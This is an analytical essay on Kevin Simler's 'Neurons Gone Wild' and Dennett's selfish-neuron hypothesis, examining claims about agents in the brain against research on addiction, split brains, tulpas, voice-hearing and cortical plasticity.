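# Kevin Simler's "Neurons Gone Wild" and the idea of agents inside the brain

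## What is "Neurons Gone Wild", and where do its ideas come from?

*Neurons Gone Wild* is an essay that Kevin Simler published on his blog, Melting Asphalt, on 10 December 2013. Simler argues that the brain is full of agents. The smallest are single neurons, which he says compete for the supplies that keep them alive. These give rise to larger agents, including drives and addictions, the conscience, the ordinary self, and in some people a hallucinated voice or an imaginary companion. He wants to explain experiences such as spirit possession in terms a materialist can accept, without dismissing the experiences. He admits at the start that he does not know how much of the essay is true.

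On his index page for *Melting Asphalt*, Kevin Simler lists "Neurons Gone Wild" as the third of four posts about *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind*, a 1976 book by the American psychologist Julian Jaynes. In the chapter that the Julian Jaynes Society reproduces as *The Bicameral Mind*, Jaynes claimed that human nature once had two parts, an executive "god" and a follower "man", and that neither was conscious. In his account, the man handled familiar tasks much as a driver steers while thinking of something else. When something new came up, the equivalent of a flat tire, he had to wait for a hallucinated voice to tell him what to do.

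Simler developed this thesis gradually. *Mr. Jaynes' Wild Ride*, from 7 October 2013, describes Jaynes's reading of the *Iliad*, in which thought and feeling occur in several separate organs and the Greeks have no word for a whole living body. It also explains that Jaynes used "consciousness" to mean introspection, which is narrower than awareness. *Accepting Deviant Minds*, published eleven days later, defends trance, possession and hearing voices as real and fairly common experiences. Simler cites a survey of 13,000 Europeans in which 27 percent had experienced some kind of daytime hallucination.

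The last post, *Hallucinated Gods*, followed on 21 January 2014. In it, Simler sets out the full thesis, dates the silencing of the gods to between about 1250 and 500 BC, and judges Jaynes more right than wrong. He also admits to some cherry-picking in Jaynes's favor, and he finds it very hard to believe that ancient people were not conscious. So the Sumerian he imagines in 2000 BC has a self much like a modern one, with gods who speak to it from elsewhere in the same brain. This theory is milder than Jaynes's, but it still requires a brain that can contain a second intelligent speaker. Jaynes placed the gods in the right hemisphere and the self in the left, which Simler thinks is plausible but not strictly necessary. In "Neurons Gone Wild", he tries to give a more general explanation of how a brain could contain such a speaker, which he took from an interview with the philosopher Daniel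 Dennett.

### Dennett's feral neurons

In *The Normal Well-Tempered Mind*, published in the online magazine Edge on 8 January 2013, Dennett (2013) says that he is trying to undo an old mistake. He had long explained the mind by dividing it into smaller minds, or homunculi, each more specialized and more stupid than the last, until the parts were simple enough for a machine to replace. He still thinks this approach, called homuncular functionalism, is basically right. His mistake was to use the artificial neuron of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts as the simplest part. Their neuron is a switch with several inputs, some excitatory and some inhibitory, which fires when their combined effect reaches a threshold. Treating real neurons as such switches was tempting because McCulloch and Pitts had shown that a network of them could in principle compute anything one wanted. By 2013 Dennett regarded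 this as a dramatic over-simplification, and he described a neuron instead as "a little agent with an agenda".

His argument starts with the ancestry of human cells, which all descend from single cells that lived on their own for about a billion years. Those cells needed considerable ability to protect themselves. When such cells joined into many-celled bodies, they lost much of this ability, and Dennett compares them to domesticated animals. Muscle cells, for example, don't normally work against the body, and we call it cancer when they do.

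Neurons may be an exception. Dennett suggests that a few mutations in control genes could have released some of the old competitive talent still in the genome, much as sheep and pigs recover their wild habits soon after they escape the farm. Feral neurons would struggle with one another for influence and survival, and could also form alliances. He thinks this loose, anarchic organization could be the secret of human creativity, but that it also makes us prone to obsessions, delusions and mental illness when one alliance gets control and upsets the balance. The well-tempered mind of his title is therefore an achievement that a brain can fail to reach. He doesn't think the whole explanation lies at the genetic level. He speculates that the risky human brain is a response to opportunities that culture opened up, which no other animal's brain tissue ever had.

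Dennett credits the idea of the selfish neuron to Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist then at MIT, who had proposed it a few years earlier in a keynote lecture to the Society for Neuroscience in San Diego. Dennett adds the feral switch and an argument from plasticity, the brain's capacity to put its tissue to new uses. When a patch of cortex loses its usual work, as in the experiments he cites on sutured fingers and blindfolded volunteers, its neurons soon take up other work. He argues that they do so because a neuron without work stops getting its neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond to signals), then begins to lose its receptors for them, and eventually dies.

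Simler quotes much of this, and says in a footnote, which links to the transcript, that he has pared down and slightly edited the remarks. Most of the wording matches the transcript, but nearly all the cuts make Dennett sound more certain. Dennett introduces the genetic switch as "my wild idea" and adds that it may exist only in our species, and there only in the cortex; Simler leaves out all three qualifications. He also changes "a lot of the neurons" to "the neurons", and "if you like, motivated" to "motivated". He omits the passage on culture and what Dennett says after it, that all of this is very speculative and that he would be "thrilled if 20 percent of it was right". Simler also attributes the argument from plasticity to "Seung and Dennett", although Dennett credits Seung only with the selfish neuron.

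A reader who has only the essay will therefore take the hypothesis to be broader and firmer than Dennett made it. Simler writes that the agency of neurons could be "the single most important fact about our brains", which is a lot to hang on a set of ideas of which their author hoped that a fifth might be right. The limit to human cortex matters as well. Without it, Simler can treat brains in general as fertile ground for agents; with it, the proposal covers one species and one part of the brain. (Dennett has some trouble with the limit himself, since the sutured fingers belonged to a monkey.)

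*Meme Streak*, Marek Kohn's review of Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, reports that Dennett was still speculating that neurons retain traces of their free-living ancestry and compete for resources because of it. *Book Summaries*, an unsigned set of notes on the book, lists "feral neurons" among the twelve "strange inversions" of ordinary thinking that the book previews. When Dennett discussed the book with Tufts Now (2020), he instead compared the brain to a termite colony. Millions of termites build a castle without a leader, and he said the brain of an architect like Antoni Gaudí is more like the colony than one might expect, with neurons "more clueless than termites or ants". The two ideas are compatible, since a termite is an agent of a sort, but the termite comparison doesn't require a genetic switch.

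### What Simler means by an agent

Simler defines an agent as "an entity capable of autonomous, intelligent, goal-directed behavior". An agent in his sense doesn't need to have thoughts, so a neuron can be one. Agency also comes in degrees. A plant has a little because it grows toward the sun, corporations and governments have it insofar as they pursue goals, and children tend to have less than their parents. He counts anything selfish as an agent, but also some unselfish things, such as a non-profit.

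The second half of the definition matters more. Simler holds that observers ascribe agency to a system, at whatever level of detail makes this useful, and that agency is not an intrinsic property of the system. A close look at the plant shows only a hormone, auxin, whose concentration governs how the stem grows, but at a coarser level it is again useful to say that the plant "wants" the sun. On this view, a system counts as an agent if treating it as one helps explain its behavior, whether or not it has free will.

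This draws on Dennett's theory of the intentional stance, which he had developed since the 1970s. Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we use what its maker built it to do, as when we trust an alarm clock to ring at the set time. In the intentional stance, we treat the system as having beliefs and goals and predict what a rational agent with them would do. For example, someone playing against a chess program assumes that it is trying to win and will notice a threat to its queen, rather than tracing its voltages. Dennett thinks that if this strategy reliably works, there is no further question whether the system "really" has goals. Simler had already applied the stance to hallucinated voices in *Accepting Deviant Minds*, where he argues that a listener does better by reasoning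 with a voice, placating it or ignoring it than by denying that it exists.

The test is easy to pass, perhaps too easy. On the forum LessWrong, where the post *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quoted the same interview, one reader brought up the red-black tree, a structure programmers use to store data. When one branch grows much longer than its sibling, the tree seems to even itself out. This looks purposeful, but the algorithm only enforces local rules that have no obvious connection to branch length. The reader suspected that the brain's reorganization was a similar kind of load-balancing. Another reader answered that bacteria eat the better of two nutrients first, and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria. Neither point settles the matter by Simler's definition. Settling it would require a case where describing a neuron by its interests lets us predict something that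 the local rules do not. The only case he and Dennett offer is plasticity, which neuroscientists already knew about.

The definition also creates a problem for a claim Simler bases on it, that the larger systems in a brain inherit agency from its neurons "pretty much for free". If agency is a way of describing neurons, they can't pass it on to larger systems. They could only pass on something physical, and the only candidate in the essay is their competition for supplies.

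### Demons, societies and a prime minister

The idea that a person is made up of many smaller persons is old. In the interview, Dennett traces it to Plato, who compared the mind to a state with rulers, guardians and workers. Simler's sources are more recent, and several come from artificial intelligence.

In 1959 the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed Pandemonium, a system for recognizing patterns. It consists of many small routines, or demons. Some each look for a single feature, such as a horizontal bar. Others each stand for a whole pattern, such as a letter, and "shriek" louder the better the evidence matches it. A final demon picks the loudest. The system can recognize letters even though no part of it can read. Simler takes from this tradition the level just above the neuron, the module, which is a small part of the mind with one narrow job, such as detecting edges, controlling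 a finger or conjugating verbs. Dennett borrowed Selfridge's demons for *Consciousness Explained* (1991), in which he attacked the idea of a theater in the brain where a single inner spectator watches everything. This helps Simler too, because if the brain has no built-in spectator, the self still needs to be explained.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, also called the parts of the mind "agents" in *The Society of Mind* (1986), but he meant less by the word than Simler does. Each of Minsky's agents does something so simple that it needs no mind, and intelligence comes from the way they work together. They have functions but don't depend on them to survive, so they resemble the "mindless little robotic slave prisoners" that Dennett finds in an ordinary computer. The idea of the selfish neuron changes this older theory. If Dennett and Seung are right, Simler argues,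 a module has a stake in keeping its job, because its neurons wither without one.

Simler arranges his agents in a pyramid of four levels, with neurons at the base, then modules, then drives and similar agents, and the self at the top. He warns against taking this picture too literally. He calls the brain a tangle and a "heterarchy", a word he borrows from Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, for a system in which no single level is in charge of all the others. The warning matters later in the essay, where an addiction can take over a person's planning and reasoning even though it sits a level below the self.

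For ideas about the self, Simler turned to Mike Travers, a software developer who, like Simler, wrote for the blog Ribbonfarm. In *Patterns of Refactored Agency*, Travers (2012) treated agency as a way of talking about things, and as a necessary fiction if it is a fiction at all. This is so close to Simler's definition that Travers may be as direct a source for it as Dennett. One of Travers's patterns is "splitting", which means viewing a single agent as a composite of several. He credits it mainly to Minsky, and before him to Freud and to Niko Tinbergen, who explained animal behavior by separate centers for separate drives. Travers recommends that people learn to name and track their subselves, but he worries that the habit could also make a person more fragmented.

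Simler quotes a passage from Travers that compares a person to a society whose parts all have private agendas. The self is "something like a prime minister", with little power of its own, and is prominent only because it has become the public face of the strongest faction. Simler takes from this the idea that the self leads by coalition and that its position depends on what the other agents in the brain are doing.

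Simler also gave Travers ideas. In 2013 Travers wrote a series of posts arguing against the idea of a simple, unitary self. In the last post, which appears on the page *About Mike Travers*, he thanks Simler for telling him about tulpas, imaginary companions that people deliberately cultivate and experience as having minds of their own. Travers found them interesting and "somewhat alarming", and saw real psychological dangers in them. Simler discusses tulpas last, as the strangest of the agents that grow in the brain, and sounds much less worried.

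## How does the essay get from neurons to selves, voices and tulpas?

Simler argues mostly by analogy and example, but the argument he published on Melting Asphalt has roughly these steps:

1. Neurons compete for the supplies that keep them alive, so each neuron is a small selfish agent.
2. A module made of such neurons therefore has a stake in keeping its job.
3. Neurons and modules band together around sources of reward and punishment, and form sub-personal agents such as hunger, an addiction or the conscience.
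4. Larger systems therefore inherit agency from smaller ones, which makes the brain unusually fertile ground for new agents.
5. The self is the dominant agent that grows there. It takes shape as the brain deals with the world, and especially with other people.
6. Growth sometimes goes wrong, so a brain can also grow extra agents that resemble persons.

Simler states step 4 without qualification but hedges the last two steps. He says the self "may be" a growth, and he adds "I think" to the claim that brains can grow extra selves.

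### Feeding an addiction

Simler's clearest example is nicotine. With the first cigarette, a new agent starts to form around the pleasure of smoking, or more exactly the neurotransmitters that smoking releases. The agent is weak at first, but each further cigarette strengthens it. It gains influence over more neurons, modules and even other agents, until it can use the smoker's own planning and reasoning to get more nicotine. When a smoker wants to quit but lights up anyway, two agents are in disagreement, and Simler thinks this may be the simplest explanation of how addicts behave. He adds that the same process is useful when the pleasure comes from food, sex, status or skill, and that it causes trouble mainly in a modern environment, where some rewards are unnaturally strong.

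As evidence, Simler cites the radio program *This American Life*, whose producers asked people to personify their addictions. One person already called the voice Stan, "the guy who tells me to smoke". Simler is clear that nobody literally heard Stan. People notice an influence on their behavior and put it into words. Their answers show how natural this way of talking is, but they are weak evidence that the brain contains such agents, because the producers had asked for this kind of answer.

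The conscience develops in a similar way, except that parents and other authorities instill it through rewards and punishments. Simler compares it to the weapons inspectors that the UN installs inside a sovereign country.

### Extra heads and extra selves

Simler expects any normal human brain to grow a self if it has enough autonomy and social contact. He imagines a girl who grows up without civilizing contact with other people. She would probably recognize herself in a mirror, but without language, norms or shame she would have no public face. Simler would call her an intelligent creature but not a person.

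He then compares the self to an embryo. As an embryo's cells divide, they form separate lines that become the head, the limbs and the organs. If an error produces two "head" lines, the animal grows two heads. More than one part of the embryo could grow a head, and only careful regulation keeps the number at one. Simler suggests that the self can have similar "birth defects".

The comparison has a gap. An embryo can build a second head because all its cells carry the instructions for one. But Simler has just argued that genes may not plan the self, and that the social environment structures it. A second self would then need its own social environment, or at least somebody who treats it as a person. Most of his examples include such a person. Spirits have priests and audiences, and a tulpa has a host who talks to it for about a hundred hours. So a cultural explanation fits the examples at least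 as well as a developmental one.

Simler takes heard voices to be separate agents that can be hostile or helpful, and mentions Joan of Arc, who credited her voices with everything good she had done. He is much more cautious about dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder. He notes that therapists may induce it, and he thinks it probably involves different states of one agent that don't share memories. He says he can't tell for certain whether tulpas are real, but he is struck by how much the advice for getting rid of one, which is to ignore it until it fades, sounds like kicking an addiction.

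Simler sees exorcism as a therapy that treats the disease as an agent. The exorcist bargains with the demon, threatens it or commands it, and may succeed simply by convincing the patient's self that it has a powerful ally. Simler guesses the practice could survive even if it helped only one patient in ten.

Internal Family Systems, a therapy that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is a secular version of this. Patients meet parts of their own mind and negotiate with them, and are supposed to learn, rather than decide, whether a part accepts the bargain. *Voluntary control of auditory hallucinations*, a 2020 review, cites a comparison in which spirit mediums were more likely than people seeking treatment to say that they could summon or stop their voices. Perhaps dealing directly with a voice gives people control over it, but people who can already silence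 their voices also have less reason to seek treatment, which might explain the difference.

### Do larger agents need selfish neurons?

Most of the essay's originality lies in step 4, but the step doesn't hold as a general rule. Agents don't always combine into a larger agent. A traffic jam has no goals, even though its drivers all want to get home. An agent can also be made of parts that aren't agents, as with Dennett's chess program, which counts as an agent by Simler's own test although its transistors have no goals. Simler grants that computers can support agency but calls them inhospitable to it, which was easier to believe in 2013, before AI agents became common on ordinary chips.

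Dennett's comparison of cells to domesticated animals also supports the opposite conclusion. An animal is a very effective agent, although nearly all of its cells have given up their independence. If bodies became agents by taming their parts, selfish neurons could just as well prevent a brain from having stable drives.

The nicotine example has a further problem. A selfish neuron needs work, but it gains nothing from one job over another, so it could do equally well in a circuit that craves cigarettes or in one that resists them. Its selfishness might explain why a circuit is hard to shut down. It doesn't explain why the circuit pursues nicotine. Reward learning does explain this: the brain strengthens whatever it was doing just before the reward, and it could do so with completely indifferent neurons. The word "feeding" hides the difference, because neurons live on glucose and oxygen. (Neuromodulators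 provide a partial link, since Dennett thinks that only neurons with work receive them.)

Simler's best reply would be to make the weaker claim that neurons pass on their need for work, rather than agency itself. If all the neurons in a coalition suffer when it breaks up, the coalition will tend to find more work, whatever kind of work it does. The claim would then be about how easily agents form. Chess programs would no longer be a counterexample, and the claim would fit his comparison of the brain to rich soil, since plants also grow in sand, but less well.

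But Simler doesn't supply the evidence this version needs. If it is right, an underused circuit should take on new work rather than just fade, for example by attaching the craving to new cues, and how hard it tries should depend on its neurons' supplies. This version also assumes that single neurons compete.

Levels 3 and 4 depend only partly on the reply. If it fails, treating a craving as an agent can still help. Travers treated subselves this way without any theory of neurons. But Simler would lose his explanation of why the brain grows agents so readily, which is also the main reason to expect tulpas and addictions to work in the same way.

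### Two agents in a split brain?

Split-brain patients are the only people on Simler's list whose brains have a known physical division. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two hemispheres, to treat severe epilepsy. In an experiment that Simler retells, researchers showed a patient's right hemisphere a command to walk to the door. When they asked what was going on, the left hemisphere, which controls speech, made up the explanation that the patient was going to get a coke. Simler concludes that each hemisphere becomes a distinct agent.

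Alexander disagrees about the evidence, writing in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Jaynes (2020) that the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's split-brain work "doesn't replicate". The work was already in dispute, as Jarrett had reported to a wider audience in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (2017). On the textbook account, a split-brain patient can respond to something on the left side of the visual field only with the left hand, because the right hemisphere sees that side and controls that hand. But Yair Pinto and colleagues had tested a patient who responded equally well with either hand or in speech.

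Even so, "doesn't replicate" is too strong. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) is a joint review by researchers from both sides. They agreed that most patients can detect and locate things anywhere in the visual field but can't compare the shapes of objects on opposite sides of it. They disagreed about what keeps the patients' behavior so unified, and concluded that they couldn't tell from the evidence whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two.

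Later work has strengthened the classical findings. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. One of them, TJ, could locate a touch on her finger with the same hand in all 26 trials, but she found the matching spot on her other hand in only 4 of 30. She also insisted that she felt nothing when an object lay in her left hand. She couldn't arrange colored blocks into a simple square with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but she then copied most of the patterns easily with her left.

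The study has limits. Some tasks had only a few trials, one patient arranged the blocks equally well with both hands, and Gazzaniga himself is among the authors. Still, all three patients failed to transfer touch information between their hands, as the classical account predicts.

Researchers still disagree about whether the two hemispheres are separate agents. At a symposium in March 2026, de Haan, Miller and colleagues presented conflicting results (*Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*). Edward de Haan reported that two patients could recognize objects anywhere in the visual field at well above chance, whether they answered in speech or with either hand. Michael Miller gave some of the newer patients a version of Pinto's task and found no sign of unified control. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) describes a patient who could combine visual information deliberately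 but not automatically, and favors the idea of a single conscious mind. Simler could therefore be right that there are two agents, but he was wrong to say that the hemispheres can't share information.

A fourth patient is more of a problem for him. Surgeons had left this man about one centimeter of the corpus callosum, and when Bekir and colleagues tested him about six years later, he showed no disconnection on any task. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found the same contrast in brain networks, which were widely disrupted only after a complete cut. If such a thin strip can keep a brain unified, a second agent in an intact brain has to remain separate despite far more connections, and split brains don't show how it could.

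### Voices and tulpas without a second agent

Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher, thinks no second agent is necessary. In *Intuitive Self-Models 4: Trance* (2024, last revised January 2026), he begins with the Spinning Dancer, a silhouette that viewers can see turning in either direction, although the screen shows only changing pixels. He argues that the brain also has to interpret its own activity. It normally attributes a deliberate action to an "Active Self" that wanted and caused it, but it can instead attribute the action to something else, such as a spirit or a hypnotist.

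His notation makes the difference clear. S(A←Z) stands for the thought of doing A with Z as its cause. A volunteer who merely obeys a hypnotist has this sequence of thoughts and actions:

S(stand←hypnotist); S(stand←Active Self); stand

In a trance, the middle step drops out:

S(stand←hypnotist); stand

The volunteer already wants to do what the hypnotist asks, so the motive is the same in both cases and only the apparent cause differs. Byrnes briefly applies this to tulpas, saying that the host's brain attributes some shifts of attention to the Active Self and others to the tulpa. Two of Byrnes's friends say that their tulpas can also move their bodies.

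Byrnes and Simler both base their discussions of possession on a chapter about masks and trance in *Impro*, by the theater teacher Keith Johnstone. Byrnes admits that he learned nearly everything he knows about trance from it. Johnstone reports that spirits act like children and have to learn to speak. To Simler, this sounds like a new agent that needs training. Byrnes thinks that speaking tends to break a beginner's trance because people associate speech so strongly with deliberate action. Johnstone's students therefore avoid speech and other adult habits, and act on impulse. Byrnes's explanation is simpler, since it requires only a person who wants to stay in the trance.

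Alexander later reviewed this work in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. He finds it enlightening, but adds that the changed interpretation must also affect behavior. People who believe that a hypnotist controls them are more likely to obey, and a silly dance no longer threatens their dignity. This helps Simler, because if a host starts to act on what the tulpa would want, treating the tulpa as an agent becomes useful, which is all his definition requires. He could accept Byrnes's whole mechanism and still call a tulpa an agent, but he would have to give up the claim that it is a separate group of neurons with its own interest in survival.

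Kaj Sotala, who later wrote a series on minds made of many agents, gives a more detailed explanation of how a tulpa forms. Sotala (2015) suggests in *Sentient companions predicted and modeled into existence* that imagining a person uses much the same process as perceiving one. The parts of the brain that model other people may not distinguish the two, so they begin to model the imagined companion. The model predicts what the companion will do, the host experiences the prediction as happening, and the experience feeds back into the model until the loop sustains itself.

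Sotala can also explain why tulpas surprise their hosts. The brain infers deeper traits from the behavior the host imagines, and these traits have consequences the host never planned. It's a good explanation of a puzzling report, although Sotala presented it as a hypothesis, without an experiment.

In his review of Jaynes, Alexander puts more weight on culture. He argues that children learn from their parents how a mind is supposed to work, including that the voice in their head is their own. He thinks people who have a weak grasp of this idea and live in a culture that expects other voices can fairly easily acquire more than one personality. His best example is multiple personality disorder, which became common in the 1980s, when psychiatrists looked for it everywhere, and rarer after their professional association told them to stop.

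Research on voice-hearing supports part of this. Luhrmann, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern the Voices of Gods, Spirits, Tulpas, and the Dead*, found that all the communities they compared teach their members to identify the voices. Lifshitz (2022), in slides on interviews with five such groups, including charismatic Christians, Ghanaian healers and people with tulpas, lists signs that people use to recognize a thought from an invisible being. The signs include that it comes more suddenly than an ordinary thought and feels less like their own work. Fully audible or visible tulpas are rare. *Voice-Hearing Across The Continuum* likewise found that, compared with patients, spiritual voice-hearers report more voices that they could confuse with their own thoughts.

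This suggests that hosts learn to sort their own thoughts, much as Byrnes and Alexander would expect. But it doesn't show where the thoughts come from, since a real second agent's thoughts would also seem sudden and foreign.

### How to tell these accounts apart

One test would be to have the host do mental arithmetic while the tulpa counts a series of tones. If a tulpa has neurons and modules of its own, the pair should do better than equally practiced people without tulpas. Byrnes and Sotala would expect no advantage. Finding none would not refute Simler, because his agents can share modules and might interfere with each other, but a clear advantage would be hard for Byrnes and Sotala to explain.

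To test whether a split brain contains two agents, de Haan and colleagues suggest having both hemispheres choose freely among several options while a scanner reads each choice from brain activity. Two independent agents should sometimes choose differently. The test would work less well for tulpas, because nobody knows which neurons to read, and a host can easily invent a different answer for an imaginary friend.

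A memory test may be more revealing. Researchers could show a list of words while the tulpa is in control and later test whether the host recognizes them. Byrnes notes that people with amnesia after a trance do worse than chance on certain tests of recall. That would be hard to do without having stored the information, so the result suggests a single system that avoids some of its memories. If hosts scored at chance, that would favor Simler.

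An experiment could test the role of culture by having two groups spend a hundred hours with an imagined character, with only one group expecting it to become independent. Alexander should predict a large difference between the groups. Sotala's loop depends more on practice, and novelists' reports that their characters seem to act on their own give him some support. Alexander himself has a friend who modeled a character in such detail that it became a lasting second personality.

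Simler's theory suggests a different experiment, in which someone neglects an established tulpa. If its neurons need the work, it should intrude more often at first, as a craving does when a smoker quits. If Sotala is right, the loop should gradually fade without that initial increase. The instructions Simler quotes warn that getting rid of a tulpa is slow and can be emotionally draining, but losing a friend can be like that too, so the warning doesn't clearly support his theory.

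## Are neurons selfish?

The selfish-neuron hypothesis combines three claims: neurons compete for something they need, this competition makes the brain flexible, and what is good for a neuron can be bad for the brain. Dennett and Simler treat these as one idea, but each claim needs its own evidence, because neurons could compete without making the brain more flexible, or compete only in ways that help the brain.

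### What do neurons compete for?

Young neurons seem to compete, and the losers die. Vertebrate embryos make far more neurons than they keep. In 1975 the embryologist Viktor Hamburger reported that a chick embryo starts with about 20,000 motor neurons for a leg and soon loses some 8,000 of them. Removing the leg bud kills nearly all of them, and grafting on an extra leg lets more survive. The usual explanation is that muscles and other targets release limited amounts of growth factors, proteins that keep young neurons from self-destructing.

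This is better evidence for Dennett than the experiments he cites, but it doesn't show that neurons are feral. A neuron that runs out of growth factor dies by a program in its own genes, which is highly domesticated behavior. The cortex, where Dennett thought the feral neurons might be, may also work differently. Derek Southwell and colleagues found in 2012 that about 40 percent of the inhibitory neurons in a mouse's cortex die after birth. They then transplanted extra ones, in numbers that varied 200-fold, and about the same fraction died each time. If the neurons had been competing for a fixed supply from the surrounding tissue, a larger share should have died in the larger transplants.

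In *Competition in the brain* (2008), Dennett said that adult neurons compete for energy and raw materials. He contrasted the brain with a computer, which distributes electricity so evenly that no circuit risks running short. But a healthy brain also keeps its neurons fairly well supplied. Blood flow rises wherever neurons become more active, usually by more than they need to replace the extra oxygen they use, and brain scanners rely on this surplus. By 2013 Dennett was talking about competition for neuromodulators instead. Neither version includes an example of an adult neuron that went short because its neighbor took more.

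The blog Conscious Entities objects that neurons are too dependent to act independently, because glial cells surround and nurture them. The objection is weak because nestlings depend completely on their parents and still compete for food. Adult neurons may compete, but the good evidence of competition between neurons comes from embryos.

### Joined fingers and five days in the dark

Dennett's argument from plasticity relies on two experiments, and he seems to have misremembered both.

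In one experiment, Michael Merzenich's group surgically joined the skin of two neighboring fingers in adult owl monkeys. Three to seven and a half months later, the researchers used microelectrodes to map which patch of skin each spot in the touch cortex responded to. The map normally has a sharp border between two fingers, and neurons on either side respond to only one of them. Allard, a member of the group, reported that the border had disappeared. Across a wide zone, neurons responded to both fingers, and the map of the joined pair looked like the map of a single finger. Control tests ruled out changes in the nerves of the hand as the cause.

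Dennett says instead that the regions for the two fingers shrank, freeing cortex for other uses, and soon recovered when the sutures came out. In *Cortical Representational Plasticity* (1988), Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues describe no such shrinkage. When they separated the fingers and immediately recorded again, nearly all the neurons they tested in the zone still responded to both. The old border may have returned later, but these recordings don't show that.

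More importantly, none of these neurons lost its input, because both fingers kept sending signals. The surgery mainly changed the timing of those signals. Joined fingers touch things together, so their signals reach the cortex together, and synapses that are active at the same time tend to strengthen. This process, called Hebbian learning, doesn't require a neuron to care about its survival. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Experience-dependent plasticity in S1 caused by noncoincident inputs*, Blake, Strata and colleagues trained two primates to compare taps on neighboring fingers, and neurons came to respond to both fingers even when the taps were at least a tenth of a second apart.

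Cutting a nerve or amputating a finger is a better test, because some neurons then lose their usual input. Merzenich and colleagues report that other parts of the hand start to take over the silent cortex almost immediately. After the loss of two fingers, however, the takeover was always incomplete, and no patch of skin moved more than about 0.7 millimeters across the map. They explain this by the layout of the incoming fibers, which branch widely and reach many neurons that they don't normally activate. In cats, a drug that blocks inhibition made the patch of skin that a neuron responds to about eight times larger, so the extra connections were already there. A neuron beyond the reach of these branches stays idle, however much it needs input. Neurons that already get plenty of input also change. When monkeys used their fingertips intensively for about an hour a day, the fingertips' share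 of the map grew.

The other experiment comes from Alvaro Pascual-Leone's group. In *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch*, Merabet, Hamilton and colleagues (2008) enrolled 47 sighted people and blindfolded some of them, chosen at random, for five days. The group had also used five days in an earlier study, though Dennett says the experiment lasted eight weeks. Everyone had four to six hours of Braille lessons a day, plus two hours of touch games such as tactile dominos.

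By the fifth day, the blindfolded group made errors on 24 percent of Braille characters and the others on 30 percent, although only 15 people had complete data. More basic touch sensitivity improved equally in both groups. Brain scans that day showed that the blindfolded group's visual cortex responded more strongly to touch, which it had not done on the third day. When the researchers disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses, the blindfolded volunteers' error rate rose from 21 to 29 percent, while the others' did not change significantly. A day after the blindfolds came off, both the scan difference and the effect of the pulses had disappeared.

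The shorter time makes Dennett's explanation seem less likely. In eight weeks, idle neurons might lose receptors, begin to wither and grow new connections. Five days is very little time for that, and a change that disappears overnight seems even harder to explain this way. Merabet and colleagues think the darkness more likely unmasked connections from the other senses that normally have little effect. They add that such changes might lead to new connections if they lasted, as they do in blind people.

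### Does the cortex take on new work at all?

Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that an area of cortex cannot acquire a new kind of processing, although synapses strengthen and weaken throughout life. They attribute most cortical remapping, in which a patch of cortex starts responding to a different body part or sense, to the strengthening of existing inputs.

One of their examples is a stroke in mice that destroyed the patch of cortex for a single whisker. Some neurons in the neighboring patches had always responded to that whisker, and these responses grew stronger, but only when the experimenters plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to use it. Neurons in these patches didn't switch to it from other whiskers. Dennett's theory predicts that spare neurons should look for work, but the neurons that took on more work here were already doing some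 of it, and they took on more because the mouse needed the whisker rather than because they needed work.

Makin and Krakauer also argue that some remapping is an artifact of how researchers draw maps. The usual method assigns each spot in the cortex to whichever finger activates it most. When researchers numbed one finger in human volunteers, the neighboring fingers seemed to take over its area. But the same change appeared in scans from before the injection when the researchers left that finger out of the comparison, because the neighboring fingers already activated the area, only less strongly.

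They are skeptical of the blindness evidence too. Repeated magnetic pulses can affect areas beyond the target, so a drop in Braille performance doesn't prove that the visual cortex was processing the Braille. And children blind from birth with dense cataracts can see something as soon as surgeons remove the cataracts, even at age 12, which would be surprising if other senses had taken over their visual cortex.

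Schone, Maimon-Mor, Makin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*. They scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards, in one case up to five years later. In each scan the participants moved their lips, toes and fingers. After surgery, this included trying to move the phantom fingers they could still feel. A program trained to distinguish the fingers using scans from before the amputation could also distinguish the phantom movements. Its accuracy was about 90 percent for two of the participants. For the third, who already had poor control of the hand before surgery, it was 67 percent after five years, still well above chance. The area for the lips, which older studies had found expanding into the missing hand's territory, stayed where it was.

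This seems at first to count strongly against the selfish neuron hypothesis, because millions of neurons lost their input from the hand and didn't switch to serving the face. Dennett could reply that they still had work, because signals from elsewhere in the brain kept them busy with the phantom hand. That may be right, but it also shows that the hypothesis can accommodate either result, since a lack of work can explain why neurons switch and continued work can explain why they don't. To test it, researchers would need to measure a neuron's supplies separately and show that it takes on new work when they run low.

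The dispute isn't over, and three people are a small sample. Schone and colleagues mention that others have found remapping in children, and that some researchers think an old map and a new one can coexist. *Fine-Grained Mapping of Cortical Somatotopies in Chronic Complex Regional Pain Syndrome* cites studies in which the missing hand's territory responded to the lips, or to whichever body part the amputee used more. In monkeys that have lost input from an arm, the hand area also responds to the face, although *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* notes that the response is much weaker than in the face's own area. *Pandora's Box*, a published comment on the amputation study, says the study doesn't discuss whether the participants had phantom limbs, but the study reports vivid ones in all three.

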